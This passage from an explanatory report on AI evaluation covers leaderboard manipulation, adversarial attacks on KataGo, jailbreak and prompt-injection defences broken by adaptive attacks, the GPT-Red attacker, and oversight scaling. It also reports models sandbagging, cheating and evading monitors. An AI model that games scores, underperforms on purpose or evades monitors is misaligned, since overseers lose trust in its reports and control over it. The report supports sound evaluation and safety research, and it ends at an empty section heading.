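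Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. It scored 1052 under one name and 1069 under the other, with four models in between. Arena objected that the intervals overlap, and the gap is indeed only about one standard error. A company that kept the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. (Neither side is neutral in this dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.)

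### Unequal matches and tuning to the judge

The number of matches matters because each one also gives data to the company whose model is playing. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of Chatbot Arena's matches, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data, compared with 30% for 83 open-weight models combined.

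"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much Chatbot Arena data helps by training three versions of a small model with the same budget but different shares of that data. The version trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version trained with 70% won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9%, down from 66.5%). Arena correctly objects that a language model judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. But it shows that a model can get much better at one kind of prompt without improving on a broader test.

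Meta went further with Llama 4: it entered an experimental version customised to suit human preferences and released a different version for download. The leaderboard's organisers wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" and said they would add the downloadable version (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a detection contest, a team could similarly tune a generator to one known judge or detector.

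Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that companies tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. But companies may still test several private versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published and a limit of about three versions at a time.

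The policy also says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased regardless of how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes between models that have been compared with each other, but it can't supply votes on new kinds of prompt for a model that has already been withdrawn from comparison.

Organisers of an adversarial contest can avoid most of this by publishing the number of versions each team tried, giving every team the same number of practice matches, and basing the final score on new matches played after each team has chosen its entry.

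### Test sets rebuilt against current systems

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time, just as an anchor does. Dynabench, which researchers at Facebook launched in 2020, tried to prevent this by asking people to write examples that the current model got wrong. Developers could then train the next model on those examples and repeat the process. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt proved that improvement can stall after three rounds, and that labelling errors make the problem worse. Arranging the rounds differently allowed more progress but made the process much more complicated to run.

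Test sets of this kind are also unfair to the model that people wrote them against. Suppose two equally good detectors each miss 20% of texts, and half of the texts that fool one also fool the other. On a test made only of texts that fooled the first detector, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%. If organisers rebuild the test this way every year, each new system will seem much better than the old one, even if it is not.

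Later leaderboards renew their tests without targeting a particular model. Chatbot Arena uses the prompts its visitors type, and in November 2025 it added an Expert ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specialised reasoning. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word the next month, so not all of its prompts are new. In Game Arena, the test gets harder as stronger opponents arrive. NIST's pilot contest kept its old summaries and added new ones.

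### When to publish a new edition

Continuing a series makes sense as long as frozen systems keep nearly the same order and spacing under the old and new conditions. Organisers should start a new edition when they change what counts as a win, for example by moving the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The text-detection contest described earlier did this when it replaced pairs of texts with single texts. A new edition is also safer when the latest systems beat nearly all the anchors more than 95% of the time, or when most of the anchors are no longer available.

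Sometimes organisers can apply a new rule to old results instead. In October 2026, Arena replaced a score for how quickly AI agents recover from failed commands with one for how rarely their commands fail. It renamed the score and said it would publish recalculated figures for past results. This is a sound way to continue a series, but it requires complete records of the old matches. Changes to the votes or prompts are harder to apply to past results. When Arena began counting votes from a different part of its site in May 2026, it warned that scores might shift, because the prompts there tended to be longer and harder. It also had to correct for two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies.

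Before closing an old edition, organisers should run a range of frozen systems under both the old and new rules and publish both sets of results. A single correction can link the two scales only if every rating differs by about the same amount. Otherwise, a chart shouldn't join the two editions with a line.

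## Testing a frozen system against an opponent trained to beat it

Even Nash averaging gives a guarantee only against opponents in the pool. The mix of D2 and D3 catches at least 74.5% of texts from G1, G2 or G3, but a team that spent a month studying both detectors might build a generator that gets nearly everything past them. Organisers can't tell from the existing table whether that would happen, so they have to let a team try to build one.

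### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a frozen system is the opponent that does best against it, out of all possible opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define exploitability as how much the best response gains above the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play optimally. For a discriminator,

exploitability = v − (the lowest detection rate that any generator can achieve against it),

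where v is the value of the game, written as a detection rate.

If the three invented generators were the only possible ones, v would be 74.5%. The best response to D3 would be G1, which D3 catches 70% of the time, so D3's exploitability would be 4.5 points. D2's would be 24.5 points, because it catches only half of G3's texts. In a real contest nobody knows v, but it cancels out when organisers compare two discriminators, so the one with the lower worst-case detection rate is more exploitable.

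Researchers can calculate the worst case exactly for some small games, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the number of possible texts is larger still. In those cases, they train an opponent and measure how well it does. The trained opponent may fall short of the best response but can't exceed it, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. If a new generator cuts D3's detection rate to 40%, the true worst case is 40% or lower.

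A failed attack gives a bound too weak to be useful. If the new generator does no better against D3 than G1 did, D3 may be robust, or the team that trained the generator may have been unskilled, short of money or unlucky. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that an empirical evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

If 300 independent attempts by one method all fail, its success rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). Further failures by the same method would lower that limit but wouldn't show whether other methods work. A failure is more informative if the same attackers, with the same budget, have broken comparable defenders, so organisers should include a defender with a known weakness to check the attackers.

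### Running the test

The procedure differs from replay because somebody builds a new attacker for each defender:

1. Freeze the defender, including its detection threshold and any limit on its computing time.
2. Decide what the attackers may know. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who see only its output and its confidence scores, and attackers who see only its output. Organisers should also say whether attackers may read a description of the defence.
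3. Set a budget in queries, computing power, money or hours of expert work.
4. Train or hire several attackers with different starting points, since one may get stuck where another succeeds.
5. Choose the best attacker on one set of tasks and measure it on a fresh set, so that a lucky attacker doesn't exaggerate the weakness.
6. Report the success rate at several points in the budget, and have people check a sample of the successes.

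Suppose the organisers of the invented contest freeze D2 and D3 and let new teams test texts on each detector while developing a generator. Each cell below gives the lowest detection rate, in percent, that any generator has achieved with that many test queries. The first column uses the existing generators.

| | No queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D2** | 50 | 47 | 42 | 40 |
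| **D3** | 70 | 64 | 45 | 15 |

If attackers are limited to 1,000 queries, perhaps because the operator closes suspicious accounts, D3 is the better choice. With 10,000 queries, D2 is much better. A report that gave results for only one of these limits would mislead readers whose systems face the other.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go provides the clearest example of a top-rated system losing to an opponent from outside its pool. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training new programs to beat a frozen copy of it. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

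Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. They then added a fixed rule to KataGo that blocked this attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of games at a search setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans.

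The attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a rating lead of about 600 points, yet the attacker loses to human amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily. No single set of ratings can fit those results. In a pool of ordinary players, the attacker would have ranked near the bottom, and KataGo's rating did not reveal the weakness. The result is also evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis, which suggests that games involving very strong players should mostly follow one ranking.

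KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the updated KataGo, which was using only a little search. After further training against the updated KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games, with KataGo searching more.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued this work by training attackers against later versions of KataGo. They also tested two defences of their own: nine rounds of alternating defence and attack, and a different type of neural network, the vision transformer. The table includes the earlier results. "Search" is the number of search steps the defender takes per move, and "Cost" is the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's.

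| Defender | Search | Cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
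| After nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

At 4,096 steps, the attackers' win rate against KataGo rose from 47% to 65% to 75% between May 2023 and May 2024. KataGo kept training against such attacks throughout, and a different attacker produced each figure. Each win rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, so the rise may reflect tighter bounds rather than KataGo becoming easier to beat.

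The nine rounds show that an attack can fail even when the defender is not robust. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker and soon beat it more than 95% of the time, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly, so the defenders they faced looked robust. But the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat every defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three defenders had benefited from attackers that got stuck in training.

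Another attacker, trained without ever meeting the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds of training had therefore made that kind of attack harder to extend to a defender that searches more deeply. They also weakened the system in ordinary play, where the 2022 KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games.

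Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the defender. The compute used to train any successful attacker is an upper bound on this minimum, because another attacker might need less. For a win rate of half, the compute used to train the defender is also an upper bound, even if no attack has been found, because a copy of the defender would win half its games against the original.

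Expressing the attacker's compute as a share of the defender's makes it easy to compare programs of different sizes, but the share depends on estimates of both. For the same defender and the same second attacker, the share is 14% in the first paper and 10% in the later one, because the later paper estimates KataGo's training compute to be higher.

### Published defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce forbidden material, and prompt injections, in which attackers try to take control of a model by hiding instructions in an email, web page or other input. Most of the original papers reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The original tests usually used fixed collections of old attacks, or general attack programs that nobody had adapted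 to the defence.

With attacks adapted to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of the 12. Some examples follow.

| Defence | Type | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against known attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Above 90% |
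| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Check that relies on a secret | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

When the set of attacks was fixed, their success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The two MELON figures show why a report has to state what the attackers knew. If the evaluation had kept MELON's design secret from them, the defence would have looked noticeably stronger than it is against someone who has read the MELON paper.

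The table isn't a sound basis for ranking the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the tasks from its original paper, which differ, and used whichever attack seemed most promising against it. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is more robust than PromptGuard, or that nobody has yet found the strongest attack against it.

Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers ample computing power, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. This is the right test for a claim that a defence is robust. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to use a defence, since one that stops casual attackers may still be worthwhile. They accept this point for detectors, which they call useful but limited.

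In a competition with more than 500 participants, the participants broke every defence they faced. An automated search tried on a subset of the same cases broke 69% of them, while the participants broke 100%. The human figure counts a case as broken if any participant succeeded, so it measures what a crowd can do rather than the skill of a typical participant.

### GPT-Red and a moving training score

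In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacking model trained against a population of defenders. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. Training took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

In a smaller experiment with one attacker and one defender, Wallace and colleagues plotted the attacker's success rate during training. It fell when the defender learned to resist an attack and recovered when the attacker found another. They call this pattern healthy, and it suggests that both sides were still responding to each other. But the curve, like the published scores in the invented contest, can't show how much either side improved.

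To find out, they ran saved attackers from different stages against the same defenders. Later attackers almost always did better against every defender, which is good evidence that the attackers improved, at least against defenders from the same run.

Attackers trained against one fixed defender did better against that defender and worse against others. This specialization is a fault in a general-purpose red-teaming model, but estimating one defender's exploitability requires it. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that attackers trained only against a frozen GPT-4.1 also worked well against models they hadn't been trained against. When attacker and defender trained together, the attacks became less varied, which could leave the defender vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

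### Tests of GPT-Red outside its training

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition that it had not trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. On ten separate data-theft tasks, it kept finding successful attacks after an untrained GPT-5.5 had stalled. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three of its goals against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

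The 84% and 13% reflect whether the attacker could first try attacks on the defender, as well as its skill. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack, and did much better when, like GPT-Red, it could try attacks on the defender first. The human figure is an average success rate, unlike the crowd's 100% in the earlier competition, so the two results don't contradict each other. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

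OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results vary enormously with the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| Strong attacks, tasks and domains held out of training | Defender resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

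The last row is the hardest test because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. A reader who saw only the first row would think the problem was nearly solved. Labelling errors also keep some of these scores below 100%.

Several of these results can be compared over time. OpenAI ran the finished GPT-Red in the same competition scenarios against each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, and its success rate fell with each release. The human attacks are also a fixed set, but GPT-5.6 already has the top score on them, so a better model couldn't score higher. The success rate during training isn't comparable over time.

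Even the comparable results show only that OpenAI's models got better at resisting GPT-Red and those human attacks. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, just as KataGo had trained on positions from the attack that beat it. KataGo then resisted the old attacker but lost to a retrained one. GPT-Red is a harder test than a replay of old attack texts because it can adjust its attacks to the defender. But the closest equivalent to the Go experiments would be to train GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 and measure again.

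### Expert hours

If every defence eventually fails, the effort needed to break it is a more useful measure than whether it breaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of forbidden requests. They have found one for every system they have tested. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

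That roughly 40-fold increase is real progress on those safeguards, but it comes from one pair of models and one team. The institute found much less progress for some other systems and types of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, compares 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were also not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

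In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for a test of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The type of request had changed since the earlier test that took 7 hours, and the experts had gained experience, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened.

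OpenAI updated the safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the version the experts attacked. Freezing the defender makes a test repeatable, but a company that notices an attack in progress can change its defences, so the result may overstate what an attacker could do to a live system. It is also weak evidence of how the system would perform after a patch.

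### The price of an attack

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost in dollars instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated toolkit against four models and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough for every domain tested, and $24 for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

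FAR.AI found the $58 attack, so a capable attacker needs to spend at most about that much. The $14,000 figure applies only to FAR.AI's toolkit, and a better method might cost far less. FAR.AI acknowledges this, and reports that expert guidance increased the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

A measurement in dollars is easier to repeat than one in expert hours, because organisers can run the same toolkit against next year's models. But the price of computing may fall, so organisers can publish the number of queries alongside the dollar figure. Developers may also train against the toolkit once they know it, so organisers can keep some attacks private, as FAR.AI does.

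Measuring the hours needed to break a defender takes more care. The organisers should use several teams, fix the teams' access and the standard for success, and record an unsuccessful 20-hour test as "more than 20 hours". If they left out unsuccessful tests, the average would cover only the defenders that the teams managed to break.

Evaluators should also record the effort needed to discover an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it. The 10-minute result in the British tests relied on a weakness that was already public, so somebody else had done most of the work of finding it. In Go, the original attack took more than 2,000 days of processor time to train, but one of the researchers then studied the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without any help from a computer. Once such an attack is public, the old estimate of the effort needed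 to beat the defender is out of date, even if neither the defender nor the test has changed.

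## What ratings tell an overseer about capability

An overseer is anyone who has to decide whether to rely on an AI system or restrict it, such as a company choosing a monitor for its AI agents. In the least-squares fit to the invented contest, D3 is rated 1269 and D2 is rated 1220. The table lists, from weakest to strongest, four conclusions an overseer might draw from ratings like these.

| Conclusion | Example | Extra evidence needed |
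|---|---|---|
| Order within the pool | D3 is the strongest discriminator in this contest | Margins of error, and checks for cycles and duplicates |
| Win probability under the same conditions | D3 will catch 91% of G1's texts | Accurate predictions of hidden matches, with the same false-alarm rate, topics and budgets |
| Skill on outside tasks | D3 is good at recognising machine-written text in general | A fixed test from outside the contest, with known answers or human grades |
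| Safety in deployment | A website that uses D3 is safe from machine-written spam | Tests against adaptive attackers, the number of attempts, and the cost of misses and false alarms |

The invented results barely support the first example, because D3 loses its lead if somebody enters a copy of G1. The second is false, since D3 catches only 70% of G1's texts. An outside test of the three discriminators would only weakly support the third, because the contest and outside rankings would match by chance one time in six even if contest ratings had nothing to do with outside skill.

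### No zero and no fixed unit

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1269 doesn't show whether D3 is any good. A contest between crude systems could produce the same results matrix as a contest between excellent ones. Anchors keep the scale steady between editions, but their own ratings are relative too.

Rating points have a fixed meaning in terms of wins, at least when the loop condition holds, but a gain of 100 points need not represent the same improvement in capability at the top of the table as at the bottom. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. In his view, benchmark scores can usually put models in the right order but can't show how much better one is than another. A straight line on a chart of ratings is therefore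 weak evidence that capability is growing at a steady rate.

Genuine material gives detection contests one natural reference point. D3 wrongly flags 5% of human texts, so a generator that it caught only 5% of the time would get past it as easily as human writers do. D3 catches G3 80% of the time, which is far above that rate.

### Checking evaluators against human judgements

Both sides can improve at tricks that are useless outside the contest. Suppose the generators learn to vary sentence length because the discriminators look at it, and the discriminators then learn to spot artificial variation. Replay would correctly show that both sides had improved, but they might do no better on texts from elsewhere.

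Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system that guards against this with fixed outside tests. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.) In their version, AI agents edit their own code and a search keeps the versions that score well. Some agents produce work, such as scientific papers or mathematical proofs, while others evaluate it. The evaluators change as follows:

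1. The search freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch and uses it to score the other agents' work.
2. Meanwhile, it tests new evaluators on a fixed set of human judgements, such as accept or reject decisions on 100 papers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the current one on that set.
4. The search then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes two standards.

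To see what this achieves, Iacob and colleagues ran the paper-writing search with and without new reviewers.

| Search | Papers accepted by the search's own reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy on human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same reviewer throughout | 100% | 78.2% |
| New reviewers | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| New reviewers, also tested on machine-written papers | 90.1% | 95.0% |

The search with the fixed reviewer produced the writer with the highest acceptance rate, but its reviewer was the least accurate (last column). The new reviewers' accuracy is somewhat inflated, because the search selected them using the same human decisions that they are scored against here. In the main experiments, which used a stronger model and 100 unseen papers, reviewers from the new system were 80% to 84% accurate, while one from a comparison search with fixed evaluators reached 88%.

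That 88% doesn't reflect how the reviewer treated machine-written papers, because the fixed test contained only human-written ones. The reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of the machine-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected for the difference by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of those from the new system's writers. They call it equally stringent on both, but no human expert judged the machine-written papers, so nobody knows what share of them deserved acceptance.

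The writers' results support a ranking better than any absolute claim. All four automated reviewers preferred the best new writer to the comparison writer, accepting on average 40.5% of the new writer's papers and 21.8% of the comparison writer's. But the individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the new writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%.

The proof-writing results show why a competitor's own evaluator shouldn't judge it. With three automated graders, the new system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of an established prover on 4.07. One of those graders had evolved alongside the new prover. Without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, which means that the prover's own grader had given it about 4.9. (Each three-grader average has a standard error of about 0.4, so even the original lead was weak evidence.)

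An outside test also depends on the quality of its labels. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift when the labels are poor, and that even good labels confine them to the judgements already in the test.

### Systems that do less than they can

A rating measures how a system performed with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of computing time. Getting a system to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can matter as much as the choice of model. In the puzzle tournament described earlier, GPT-5.5's rating was 706 points lower at low effort. In a coding experiment by Iacob and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at low effort passed 68.8% of 28 unseen tasks with standard software around it and 82.1% with software that their search had written. If the tasks were an opponent, the gain would be about 127 rating points.

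Poor instructions can make monitors look weak too. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy. Giving seven of them a procedure to follow raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

A system might also hold back deliberately, for instance because a high score would lead to restrictions. The overseer may overlook a useful tool if a discriminator is underrated, but an underrated generator is more dangerous because it makes every discriminator look better. Suppose G3 spoils half of its texts on purpose. If D3 catches 95% of the spoiled texts and 65% of the others, its detection rate is 80%. The overseer would expect 20% of G3's texts to get through, but 35% will once G3 stops holding back.

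If a system consistently holds back, more matches won't reveal it. Organisers can ask several independent teams to get the best performance from each system, and investigate any system that fails easy items while passing harder ones. They can also look at the system's reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning for this purpose. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. It also found many cases of cheating, which can make a system look better than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in the results. This evidence is useful but relies on the company's answers being accurate and on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing.

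### Human time as a unit

METR also measures capability in a unit that doesn't depend on other AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If h is the model's horizon and t is the human time for a task, the model's log-odds of success are

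β(log h − log t),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is like a rating formula in which the task is the opponent, except that human time sets the opponent's strength. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task.

Contest ratings alone cannot show that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer. They found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

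A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

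The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 10-hour horizon could really be 4 hours or 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

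Time horizons don't remove the gap between test tasks and other work. The November report also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show how misleading it can be to apply a horizon to other work. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the internal work differs from those tasks in many ways.

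Another approach is to measure how much human time a better model saves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Organisers of a detection contest could borrow the idea by having trained readers judge a fixed set of texts at the same false-alarm rate. They might find, for example, that D3 catches as many of those texts as a reader who spends ten minutes on each. That finding would mean the same thing even if every other competitor changed.

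### Predicting oversight from general capability

Overseers also want to know in advance whether a trusted model can supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from the gap in general capability between the two models. They used 14 language models and four games, in which the overseer judges a debate, audits code, looks for a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, or monitors an AI in a simulated scenario.

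Models played both roles, and each game produced a matrix of results for overseers against the models they oversaw. Engels and colleagues fitted Elo-type ratings to each matrix, giving every model one rating as overseer and another as the model being overseen. They compared these with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, their measure of general capability.

They expected the relationship to follow a curve with two plateaus. If g is a model's general rating, its rating in one role of a game is

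- E₁, when g is below g₁,
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂,
- E₂, when g is above g₂.

Below g₁, the model is too weak for extra general capability to help. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points to the model's rating in the game. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, as two perfect tic-tac-toe players do. Ratings in a simple counting game showed all three parts, with some deviations among the weaker models.

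How quickly ratings rose with general capability varied widely across the oversight games. In the debates and the simulated scenario, overseers' ratings rose while those of the overseen models stayed roughly flat. In Mafia, both rose, but the overseers' ratings rose faster. In code auditing, the overseen models' ratings rose faster because stronger models more often produced entries that met the game's technical requirements. Those entries were no more likely to deceive the overseer, so part of what looked like skill at evading oversight was ordinary programming ability.

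Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict what happens when the overseen model is 400 points stronger in general rating, a gap equivalent to 10-to-1 odds in Arena votes. They allowed oversight to proceed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

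For example, suppose both slopes are 1 and the overseer starts level with its target in the game's own ratings, despite being 400 points weaker in general. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the overseer at each step leads by 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Adding another step lowers this to 56%, because there are more chances to fail.

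With the best number of steps for each game, the predicted success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code auditing and 9.4% for the simulated scenario. A debate judge would be right half the time by guessing, so debate's much higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it is the safest.

These figures depend on several strong assumptions. The 14 models span only 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the measured range. The predictions also assume straight lines with no plateaus. If overseers reached a plateau first, the real rates would be lower, and if the overseen models did, they could be higher. The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model can be trusted once it has passed oversight. The overseen models were also only prompted to act as adversaries, and Engels and colleagues note that models trained to do so would be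 more realistic. They left out one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it refused so often to play the simulated scenario. The four percentages are best treated as an illustration of the method, but the differences in slope are a good reason not to assume that a stronger model is always a better overseer.

Later work is mixed on the link with general capability. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which the relative strength of the agent and its monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected side tasks. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) uses the idea of a capability gap to study deception in negotiations between unequal models. By contrast, *The Oversight Gap* found almost no relationship between its monitors' shortfalls and their general capability (a rank correlation of 0.15). With nine models, though, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would be statistically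 significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

### The same score with higher stakes

Even an accurate win probability is a poor measure of harm. Suppose attackers send 1,000 texts a month and the discriminator catches 80%, so 200 get through. If both sides improve equally and attackers start sending 10,000 a month, the detection rate is still 80% but 2,000 get through. Each text that gets through may also do more harm, because the generators have improved or because people now rely on the system for more important work.

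*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much is achieved. (*The Oversight Gap* uses the term for a monitor's shortfall in accuracy.) A contest measures part of an organisation's ability to oversee, and that ability can stay the same while the need for oversight grows. An organisation may also not use all of its ability, perhaps to save money. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of the attacks it checks stops only 40% of all attacks if it checks half of the traffic.

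Frequency matters most when a single failure would be permanent. Engels and colleagues point out that if each occasion carries a probability p of losing control for good, the chance of still being in control after n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance falls to half after 69 occasions, which takes almost six years at one occasion a month but about 16 months at one a week.

The share of a detector's flags that are false alarms also depends on conditions that the contest doesn't measure. Suppose D3 checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 come from G3 and the rest from people. It catches 80 of G3's texts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct. If half of the texts came from G3 and D3's error rates stayed the same, 94% of its flags would be correct, but its rating would not change.

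### The case for relative scores

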